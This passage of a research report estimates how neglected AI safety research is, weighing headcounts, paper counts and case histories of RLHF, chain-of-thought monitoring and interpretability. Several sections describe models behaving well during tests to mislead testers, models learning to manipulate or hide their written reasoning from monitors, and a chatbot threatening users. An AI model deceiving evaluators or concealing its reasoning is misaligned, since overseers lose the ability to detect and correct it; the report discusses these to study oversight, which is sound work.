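*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* also found that funders had shown little interest in cancer trials in African countries. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* similarly found that researchers in middle-income countries led only a handful of blood cancer trials, although the number of people with these diseases is rising fast there.

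These patterns are consistent with companies studying the diseases of people who can pay, but they are much weaker evidence than the work on trial length, because poor countries also have fewer specialists and less equipment for running trials. Neither study separates a lack of customers from a lack of hospitals able to do the research.

### How hard it is to redirect scientists

A funder who finds a neglected problem might hope to attract existing researchers to it. The NIH tries to do this by setting money aside for particular diseases, methods or groups of patients. According to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the NIH and most other science funders have long assumed that scientists will adjust their plans in response.

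*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) tested this by looking at which scientists applied to 453 such calls from 2006 to 2009. The calls differed in how much money they offered and how closely they matched each scientist's earlier work, so Myers could estimate how much money it took to make up for a poor match. Researchers generally prefer to stay in their own area, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. A 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change of topic, took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

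Myers also estimated how productive the grants were and found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeting.

The study's main limitation is that the NIH did not choose its topics at random. It uses these calls partly to fill gaps that scientists have left, so the topics may be unusually unattractive and the price of switching unusually high. The study also covers biomedical researchers, many of whom have laboratories built around one line of work. Someone who trains language models may need less money to change topic, since much of the code and equipment stays the same. The price is also for moving established scientists, so it is a poor guide to the cost of training new ones, who have less to give up.

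Even if it took much less money to get researchers to switch topics in machine learning than in other sciences, a small grant would not move mainstream researchers to a neglected safety problem. The same switching cost would reduce the gains from moving safety specialists between problems in the previous section's model.

### What predicts neglect, and whether it applies to AI safety

Together these studies point to four features of a problem that make private neglect more likely:

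- the company cannot capture most of the benefit;
- results arrive late;
- success is hard to observe;
- the problem is far from what researchers already do.

**Companies cannot capture all the benefits of their research.** Budish and colleagues give the example of a trial to test whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. No company would pay for it, because anyone could use the answer for free. Budish and colleagues also cite estimates that drug companies, even with patents, generally capture only 2% to 20% of the social value of their inventions.

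Much of AI safety looks similar. Rivals can copy a published method for controlling a model, and most of the people the method protects will never be customers of the company that developed it. Reliability is an exception because customers pay for it.

A catastrophe caused by an AI company's product could kill the company's own staff and owners, whereas a drug company's managers face no such danger from neglecting a prevention trial. This gives people at AI companies a personal reason to work on severe risks even if no customer asks them to. But a company with 5,000 staff employs fewer than one in a million people alive, so its staff's own safety is a tiny part of what is at stake. Being careful also cannot protect them if a competitor is careless. Self-interest should therefore produce some safety research, but less than everyone else would want.

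**Late results.** The patent part of the cancer findings probably does not apply to AI. If AI products become obsolete within a few years, a 20-year patent covers nearly all of their useful life. With δ at 0.5 instead of 0.95, more than 99.9% of that life is under patent after a 3-year project. Impatience may still apply, especially if companies are racing each other. Research that pays off only when much more capable systems exist competes for staff with work that could improve the next release. But fast progress could also help by shortening the wait for those systems.

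**Success that is hard to observe.** Evidence from blood cancers suggests that companies will take on slow problems once somebody provides an early measure of success that customers or regulators accept. If so, a dedicated safety researcher may achieve more by building a good safety test than by running her own experiments, because companies can then work towards passing it.

Private researchers may work towards the measure instead of the goal. *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care* criticises regulators for approving cancer drugs on evidence such as tumour shrinkage, which does not reliably predict whether patients benefit. Safety tests may have a worse version of this problem if models are deceptively aligned, because such models would behave well during tests in order to mislead the testers.

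**Distance from existing work.** Myers's results suggest that mainstream researchers will take up safety problems close to their current work, such as making models follow instructions, long before agent foundations, which needs different training and has no obvious product. Distance may be the easiest feature to change, since a few dedicated researchers can restate a distant problem in terms the mainstream already uses.

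## Counts of how much outside research bears on safety

Using the formula for the value of one more safety researcher requires a figure for M, the outside work that counts towards safety. In 2020 the AI researcher Gavin Leech tried to estimate M for universities. Advocates for more AI safety funding often pointed out how little the field received, and one tally came to $9.09 million. That tally left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than safety, and Leech wanted to know how much they added.

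### Leech's model

Leech began with the size of the field. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He then estimated what share of their work was relevant to controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI):

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR is the share of all academic AI work that is relevant to AGI safety.
- C is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable.
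- S is the share that aims to make current or near-future systems safe ("short-term safety").
- CS is the fraction of capability work that also helps with short-term safety.
- SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of AGI.

The first term covers capability work that happens to help with safety. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, gave the example of a cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust. It might throw away dusty valuables or tear open a cushion to reach the dust inside. Nobody can sell such a robot until someone finds a better way to give it goals, so a robotics team may work on a problem that safety researchers also study. The second term covers research on the safety of current systems.

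Finally, Leech applied an 80% relevance discount, so an hour of academic work on a neighbouring problem counted a fifth as much as an hour of work aimed directly at AGI. He chose what he considered a very high discount so that his estimate would be hard to dismiss as too generous to academia.

Leech used a range of guesses for each input. As a simpler example, suppose that C is 0.9, S is 0.05, CS is 0.1 and SL is 0.2. The first term is then 0.018 and the second is 0.01, so SR is 0.028. That is about 2,350 of the 84,000 academics, or 470 after the discount. Starting from 103,000 academics gives about 580 after the discount.

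Leech compared his results with the group he called "EA safety", after the effective altruism movement, which funded and staffed much of it. This group is close to what this report means by dedicated safety researchers. He had only partial lists of its members. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, and he knew of 37 people who worked on safety full-time. A review of the field's 2019 output covered about 110 researchers. A mailing list had 400 members, but almost all were junior. His discounted count of 470 academics would be at least as large as any of these figures, and he concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as the dedicated researchers' contribution.

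He meant this as a cautious estimate. He left out companies, which published about a tenth as many AI papers as universities, and every academic field other than computer science. He also left out the best-known university safety centres, because he had already counted them as dedicated safety research. He did not count academia's experienced supervisors, its influence on policy or its access to government money.

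Leech doubted the result should change how highly people ranked AI safety among the world's problems, because the total effort was still tiny compared with spending on capabilities. But he expected academic safety work to keep growing, and thought it could eventually far exceed the work of dedicated researchers.

### How much depends on SL

Because SL appears in both terms, the formula can be written as SR = SL × (C × CS + S). Doubling SL therefore doubles the answer. With the other inputs as above, the results are:

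| SL | Relevant academics, out of 84,000 | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | about 120 | about 24 |
| 0.05 | about 590 | about 120 |
| 0.2 | about 2,350 | about 470 |
| 0.5 | 5,880 | about 1,180 |

Nobody has measured SL. If it were 0.01, academia would add little to the work of 110 dedicated researchers, and at 0.5 it would contribute more than ten times as much as they do. Leech acknowledged that if short-term and long-term safety were different kinds of problem, the relevance of academic work would be close to zero, and it would be a mistake to treat that work as a weaker version of long-term safety research.

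The formula also applies the same SL to both terms, which assumes that the safety by-products of capability research are as useful for controlling AGI as research designed to make systems safe. If SL were 0.1 for the by-products and 0.2 for the rest, the discounted total would fall from 470 to about 320.

How much to discount these academics' work is no better known. One commenter guessed that someone's research on a relevant topic might be only 10% less useful if that person had never heard of the risk of an AI catastrophe, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. With 2,350 relevant academics, a 10% discount leaves the equivalent of about 2,100 dedicated researchers, and a 98% discount leaves 47.

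### Objections to the model

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought Leech had about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions of the two groups. He expected the true discount to be larger, because alignment probably requires focused attention and people trying to do something else will rarely solve its core problems. He suggested estimating the value of what each group had produced instead of counting people. By that measure, he estimated that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work.

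Shlegeris's estimate implies a much higher discount than 80%. If 110 dedicated researchers did 70% of the work, everyone else did as much as about 47 more dedicated researchers would have. For 2,350 academics to add up to 47, the discount would have to be 98%, or higher if companies did some of the remaining 30%. If outside work is a perfect substitute, a new recruit adds one part in 580 under the 80% discount and one part in 157 under Shlegeris's estimate, nearly four times as much.

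Shlegeris also found a tension in Leech's evidence. As a rough check on the model, Leech had listed nine academic contributions to safety from the previous two decades, then named two pieces of work by dedicated researchers from a single year that seemed more significant than any of the nine. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones he knew about, and that someone who knew more about AI would find many more. He agreed that value would be a better measure than headcount, and asked whether anyone knew of a review that had measured it. The 70% is an impression from someone judging the work of his own community, so it is better evidence of how far informed people disagreed than of how large the discount should be.

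Another commenter argued that the discount should grow over time. General progress in a field helps with every nearby problem by improving tools and understanding of the basics. But as a field grows, it branches, and undirected effort spreads over more topics. A hard problem that is nobody's main interest gets a shrinking share of attention. On this view, past machine learning research may have helped alignment a great deal while the next thousand papers help much less, unless alignment becomes one of the field's main interests.

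A third commenter expected the reverse for the most fundamental questions. This person thought progress on hard mathematical or philosophical problems would probably come by luck, from academics who are free to follow their curiosity and already have the relevant knowledge. That could happen, but funders cannot plan around it because it depends on luck.

Leech thought his argument was sound even though his numbers were wrong. The argument assumes only that academic work overlaps somewhat with long-term safety, which is hard to deny, but that shows only that AI safety is less neglected than a count of specialists suggests. Deciding whether to hire another specialist requires knowing how large the overlap is, and five years later there was still no good estimate. Reviewing developments in 2025, Leech said he wished he could give a single number for the net change in safety, including the part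 of capability progress that helps alignment, but couldn't.

### How many people do dedicated safety research

The number of dedicated researchers, D in the formula, should be easier to find. Stephen McAleese has estimated it organisation by organisation. In 2022 he estimated that the field had about 300 full-time technical workers and 100 people in non-technical work such as policy. His 2025 estimate was about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers.

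To make the 2025 estimate, McAleese searched for safety organisations on the web and with an AI research tool, then guessed the number of full-time staff at each from its website, LinkedIn page and published work. Readers soon pointed out that the first version listed Apart Research twice. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley estimated that the center had 18 technical staff, where McAleese had 10, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese credited a Cambridge centre with 25 people working on AI governance, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

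McAleese also assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, so he counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This makes the early field look too large, which means his estimate of 21% annual growth in technical staff is probably too low.

Staff counts at the leading AI companies are a much bigger source of doubt. McAleese counted 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Olson (2026) made a rough count of safety staff at the leading companies in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her total as about 373 full-time people at the same three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of a workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 15. Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the technical total from about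 600 to about 890. But Mentat points out that the count doesn't define safety work, and some of the 373 may do jobs that McAleese would have called non-technical or not counted.

Counts for 2026 differ even more. *PSA*, a short essay by two people who work in AI safety, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. It listed only the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. It classed most of the remaining safety community, including people who test models for dangerous abilities or work on policy, as helping indirectly. One researcher replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, because much of what they learn from current models will still matter for more powerful ones. Todd is confident that thousands of people work on misalignment, not tens of thousands.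 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* also gives a few thousand, but its figure covers all of the most important challenges from AI together.

Part of this disagreement is again about SL. *PSA* and its critics mostly agree on what people are doing, but they disagree on whether making today's models behave well is progress towards aligning superintelligent ones. Leech applied SL only to academics, but many dedicated researchers also study current models, so a low SL would shrink their contribution too. Someone who thinks nothing learned from current models will carry over should conclude that outside work hardly matters and that most of the dedicated field is working on the wrong thing. For that person, the next researcher is very valuable, but only if she works on one of the few remaining topics.

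### The safety share of AI papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a classifier to find safety research in a large collection of academic articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. The annual number more than quadrupled in that time, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too. Safety articles were cited more often, with an average of 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

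ETO's newer data for 2019 to 2024 include 11,829 safety articles with American authors. That is 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. American output grew by 66% over those years and Chinese output by 365%.

Most of this research has little to do with severe risk. ETO counts any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes research on explaining a model's decisions, on bias in its training data and on its ability to cope with noisy inputs. The ten companies with the most articles include Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The definition also leaves out some work that matters for severe risk. Articles that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify, and much agent foundations research does that. ETO warns that people who worry mainly about longer-term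 dangers may have a different body of research in mind.

The 2% is still useful as an estimate of S, which in Leech's formula is the share of AI work on short-term safety. Using 0.02 instead of the illustrative 0.05 lowers the result from 470 discounted academics to about 370. The change is small because, with these inputs, most of the relevant work comes from capability research through CS and SL. Better counts of safety papers would therefore reduce the uncertainty about M only slightly.

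A 2026 project used a narrower definition that separated the safety of advanced models from fairness, explainability and ordinary reliability. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, based on their titles and abstracts. The project found 9 safety papers in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's papers, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, with one of the year's three conferences still to come.

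They also searched the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text had one, or about 16%. Leech had predicted that academic work might come to dwarf the dedicated community's, and by number of conference papers it has.

But a paper without such a link may still be dedicated research. An academic may have chosen the topic because of severe risk without taking money from a safety funder, and the search missed roughly a tenth of the links that existed. The project's creators also didn't score how much each paper helps to reduce severe risk, because they had found that language models judge this badly and that people sometimes disagree.

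The topics of these papers are partial evidence against the objection that a branching field neglects hard problems. Alignment has become one of the field's main interests since 2020, but the growth has helped some safety problems much more than others. Interpretability (the study of how models work inside), alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) account for 73% of the 2,328 safety papers. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and 9 are about control, meaning ways to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its overseers. Part of the gap exists because a lot of dedicated safety research appears in reports and blog posts and never goes to a conference.

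### How Critch's forecasts have fared

Critch's 2020 ratings allow a more direct test because he forecast which areas outsiders would take up. He rated ten research areas for their usefulness in preventing human extinction or something comparably bad. He also rated how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. The table compares five of these areas with the 2019–2026 conference counts and McAleese's 2025 list, though the categories match only loosely.

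| Area | Usefulness, out of 10 | Neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030 (forecast) | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 298 papers on adversarial robustness, the largest safety topic in 2020–2022 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5, 1, 0 | 457 papers on alignment training |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5, 4, 0 | 45 papers on multi-agent safety |
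| Interpretability | 8 | 8, 6, 2 | 657 papers; about 120 full-time staff at organisations in this category |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9, 8, 7 | 27 papers; about 8 full-time staff |

Critch's forecast that companies would take up interpretability looks right so far. He reasoned that developers who can see what their systems are doing can improve them faster. Interpretability is now the largest safety topic at the conferences, and McAleese's list includes Goodfire, an interpretability company with 29 people. But a third of the staff in this category work at Anthropic, where many people also have safety reasons for the work, so the growth does not show that commercial demand alone would have produced it.

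Interpretability research also comes in more than one kind. A commenter on Leech's model thought that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did very little to show how models work. The commenter argued that most of it aimed to make users trust a system and did not check whether they should. The conference project partly avoids this problem by putting general explainability in a separate category.

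*Robustness* and *preference learning*, which means learning what people want from their choices, have also gone roughly as Critch expected. He pointed out that businesses need reliable products and that advertisers had always needed to model preferences. The same commenter, who was installing medical imaging models in hospitals, described having to build further models to catch unusual images and check that each scan showed the right part of the body, work that required no money from safety funders.

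*Multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which trains several AI systems that interact, is harder to judge. Critch expected the area to grow very popular without paying more attention to society's interests. The 45 papers cover only the area's safety side. They fit his prediction about society's interests, but they are a weaker test of his prediction about popularity. Interest may be rising, since Leech's 2025 review of safety research needed a large new category for work that starts from interactions between many agents.

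*Agent foundations* seems to have become more neglected, although Critch expected a slight improvement. He estimated that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the area's main contributor in 2020. McAleese lists MIRI's technical work as ending in 2024 and counts the institute under advocacy after that. Without MIRI, the organisations he put under agent foundations had about 8 full-time staff in 2025. The true number is somewhat higher, because Google DeepMind and some universities do related work.

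The forecasts were thus fairly accurate about where commercial demand would lead. They also suggest that outside work should not all be counted alike. The three areas Critch expected to be least neglected by 2030, with scores of 0 or 1, are also the three he rated least useful. He thought progress in preference learning mainly helps companies release powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to agree on international rules for them. If he is right, the areas that most make safety look crowded are the least useful for reducing severe risk. But both sets of scores come from one person, who admitted that his view of preference learning was unpopular, and a low opinion of commercially useful research could have influenced both.

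### What adding people together assumes

Leech counted academics at a discount and added them to dedicated researchers, as any single headcount for the field requires. Adding them treats the two kinds of work as perfect substitutes (r = 1 in the model of marginal value). That assumption can't be tested with the headcount, and the conclusion depends on it. With 110 dedicated researchers, outside work equivalent to 470 more, logarithmic returns and equal weights, doubling the outside work would cut the value of the next dedicated researcher by about 45%. If the two kinds of work were complements (r = −1), the same doubling would raise that value by about 10%.

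The total also depends on whether a person is classed as inside or outside the field. In 2020 Leech used the Stanford Center for AI Safety as an example of useful outside work, because it studied many relevant topics without mentioning AGI. McAleese's 2025 list includes it as a safety organisation with 20 full-time staff. Leech's discount would reduce those 20 people to 4 if the centre were classed as outside the field, even if they did the same work.

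A headcount also counts a student and an experienced supervisor equally. A review of hiring in AI safety in spring 2026 estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year, several times McAleese's count of technical workers. The review found that experienced researchers who could supervise them were scarce, though it noted that nobody had published a reliable count of the whole field. Leech pointed out that universities have many more senior people. If they can supervise newcomers well, they make each newcomer more valuable. Shlegeris doubted that they could, because he thought most academic supervisors of safety research had little useful to say about long-term alignment.

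The clearest example of a complement in the debate over Leech's model is formal methods, which are techniques for proving that a program meets a written specification. One commenter argued that they were not yet much use for AI safety because nobody can write the specification. There is no formal definition of recognising a kitten, let alone of not manipulating people. Academics keep improving the proof techniques anyway. If a safety researcher precisely defined even one such property, those academics could work on proving that programs have it, and her definition would be more valuable because of the improvements they had already made.

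## Case histories of methods that passed between mainstream research and safety research

The histories of particular safety methods give some evidence about whether each method needed progress outside safety research, and whether outsiders would have invented it anyway. A headcount can't show either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that his company's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His examples are training on human feedback and reading a model's written reasoning. Interpretability and robustness to hostile inputs are harder tests of his claim.

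### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward, which is hard for a task like cleaning a table. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the rule with a second model, the reward model, which is trained on people's choices to predict what they prefer.

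Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got this to work on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers fitted the reward model to these choices by assuming that

P(a person prefers clip A to clip B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the model predicts for each clip. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's total is higher by 1, it is about 73%. Meanwhile the program practised against the predicted rewards, and people compared new clips as its behaviour changed. It needed feedback on less than 1% of what it did, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward rule by hand.

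Six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the paper. They cited worries about AI systems whose objectives do not match human values, but they also wanted to extend reinforcement learning to more tasks. Paul Christiano's reasons were mainly about safety. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that he had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it on their judgements. He expected the basic version to have problems, because people cannot always judge the consequences of an action and a model might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He wanted to build it anyway so that researchers could study those failures and work on fixes. Most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they were not interested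 in the problems that would come later.

Academics had been training programs on human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. The earlier experiments used much simpler tasks. The 2017 paper's main contribution was to combine human feedback with deep neural networks, which mainstream researchers had recently made good at games and simulated movement.

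**Waiting for language models.** In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford, an OpenAI colleague, tried the method on an earlier kind of language model. The results did not look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first project on language models in 2019, while other people at the company were building GPT-2. A follow-up project made the method seem ready for products. Christiano had expected this progress to be about 2.5 times faster. He had also expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, to start working on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need.

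Progress outside safety research therefore strongly complemented this work. The same people with the same idea got little from a 2017 language model and a great deal from its successors. Christiano thinks this is the best argument against the value of starting early, because most of the follow-up work went well only on models later than GPT-3, and safety researchers could have spent the intervening years on something better suited to small models.

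**Commercial adoption.** The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made RLHF famous, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the method with enabling ChatGPT's success. Developers now usually train a model to imitate good answers, then apply RLHF, and then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Companies do this because customers like the results. Large commercial teams already work on making RLHF produce friendlier answers, so one more dedicated researcher doing that adds very little. A researcher who studies where RLHF fails, however, has much more to work with than Christiano had in 2017.

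Christiano's post started a long argument in its comments, where he maintained that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He thought John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would probably have developed RLHF or something equally good, since he specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano also thought ChatGPT was popular mostly because it had a free, convenient chat window and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. On this view, training a model to imitate good conversations would have had nearly the same effect.

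A critic replied that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training by then, apart from Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded or joined. The critic added that Schulman was a poor example of an outsider because he cared about safety too. DeepMind had in fact trained a dialogue model with human feedback by September 2022, but Irving had moved there and helped lead the work, so that case supports the critic more than Christiano.

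The two also disagreed about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. The critic concluded from this that the next best method after RLHF did not give a usable product. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, which gave users an extra way to manipulate it, so comparing it with ChatGPT doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

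Christiano is probably right that somebody would eventually have developed RLHF, given the academic precursors and the money at stake. But the method had been public for more than five years when ChatGPT came out, and most of the labs using it on language models employed the original researchers or their colleagues. Safety researchers probably brought RLHF forward by a year or more, though nobody can check this.

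Developing a method earlier also does harm if it leaves less time before dangerous systems arrive. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic's figure for ChatGPT was 8 to 16 weeks. Both are guesses, but even 16 weeks is short compared with the years of research that RLHF made possible. The critic worried most that ChatGPT drew Google and Microsoft into a race, and that effect is harder to estimate.

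### Reading a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its *chain of thought*, before it answers. OpenAI saw its first convincing results from training models to reason this way in mid-2023. The training was meant to make models more capable, but it also produced text that overseers could read. If a model needs several steps to work out how to cheat on a task, its plan may appear in that text.

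According to Pachocki, the model's written reasoning can be informative because OpenAI rewards the result of the reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself. Training then gives the model no direct reason to make its thoughts look better than they are. If graders also marked down suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them without giving up the behaviour. The method covers only what a model works out in writing, so it can miss a bad tendency that needs no written reasoning.

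Mainstream work supplied nearly everything in this case, and dedicated safety concerns contributed mostly the decision to leave the model's chain of thought alone. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024. Pachocki says the main reason was to protect the reasoning from pressure to look presentable, since a company that shows customers all of it will soon want to tidy it. A secondary reason was to keep competitors from training their own models on the text.

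If nobody had cared about severe risk, reasoning models would almost certainly still have appeared at about the same time, because they are so useful. OpenAI might well have hidden their reasoning for commercial reasons alone. It is less clear that it would have refrained from training on the reasoning, since refraining has no obvious commercial benefit. The rule against such training took few hours of work, so counting researchers or papers would miss most of its value.

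OpenAI came to depend on this monitoring to study how its models behave in situations that differ from their training. By September 2026 Pachocki was reporting that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.
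- Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing anything down.

All three come at least partly from the same general progress that produced the tool. Outside progress first made it easy for safety researchers to monitor a model's reasoning, then began to undermine that ability within about two years. The simple model of marginal value can't represent this loss because outside work only accumulates in it. A better model would let some of M lose its value over time, much as research on old models does.

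An additional researcher who planned to read chains of thought for signs of trouble will probably achieve less as the text becomes less reliable. One who works on keeping the text reliable, or on replacing it, has become more valuable, because developers now depend on a form of oversight that is weakening. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a network's internal activity. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress in general, which would also give companies a commercial reason to pay for this research.

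### Interpretability

A neural network contains many small units called neurons, each of which computes a number from its inputs and passes it on. Image recognition researchers were studying these neurons years before AI safety was much of a field. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2012 onwards that found neurons matching recognisable concepts.

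Researchers then found neurons that responded to unrelated things. One in InceptionV1, a Google image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. For example, 100 neurons can form 4,950 different pairs. In 2023 Anthropic concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to study.

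**Borrowed mathematics.** To recover the concepts, safety researchers turned to *sparse coding*, which neuroscientists had used in the 1990s to explain how the brain represents images. Suppose x is the list of numbers in one layer of the network as it reads a word. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns a large dictionary of patterns d_1, d_2 and so on, and approximates x as

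x̂ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

where each f is the strength of one pattern, and none is negative. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + …)

The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few patterns describe any one word. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers hoped each pattern would correspond to a single concept.

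Early results on a tiny model were encouraging, and tens of millions of dollars went into the field. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that different teams then built different dictionaries for the same model. A pattern that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to unrelated text. It also reports that simpler methods generally did as well as the dictionaries, or better, at practical jobs such as lie detection.

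**Back to neurons.** *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that ordinary neurons describe a language model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoders do, without the need to train a second network. In October Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped to popularise the idea of superposition, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes.

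Part of his explanation is that mainstream research helped by accident. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later design changes that other people had made to help deep networks learn. He could then easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer.

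But design changes cannot explain all of the improvement. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old language model. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The network has not changed, so the difference must come from better tools, more capable AI assistants to run them, or a looser idea of what counts as one meaning. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the reactions, warns that the earlier 1.7% and the later 90% are not directly comparable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought Cammarata's definition was too loose and his essay was "not a significant update to the big picture".

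In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic made the question more precise by looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model makes the model more likely to write "John". It is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, which looks like arbitrary mixing judging only by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

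This makes single neurons easier to read, but a whole model may still be too hard to understand. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) held the error to the same 2.9% in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Because the largest has 36 times as many neurons, the number needed for each word or part of a word still rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Progress outside safety research may be making each neuron clearer while giving researchers many more of them to understand together. Nanda also worries that neurons that look harmless could have a harmful effect in combination.

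Dedicated safety researchers kept studying how networks work in detail when that had little commercial use, and they are now turning their findings into safety tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to help an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, though this usually worked less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Their neuron analysis helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it.

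Without these researchers, academics would probably have continued to study individual neurons out of curiosity, and companies might have taken up the subject later. There is now commercial interest, and investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026. But Goodfire drew on people and ideas from the safety community, so it is weak evidence of what the market would have done alone. All the 2026 studies needed models that other companies had built and released, and few safety groups could have paid to train their own.

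If Cammarata is even half right, many dedicated safety researchers spent about three years building elaborate tools to untangle networks that were not very tangled. The tools may still prove useful, and the work taught people a lot about how to test an explanation. But while most of a small field was following one theory, additional researchers who followed it probably contributed less than a headcount would suggest, and a few who doubted it would have contributed much more.

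### Robustness to adversarial inputs

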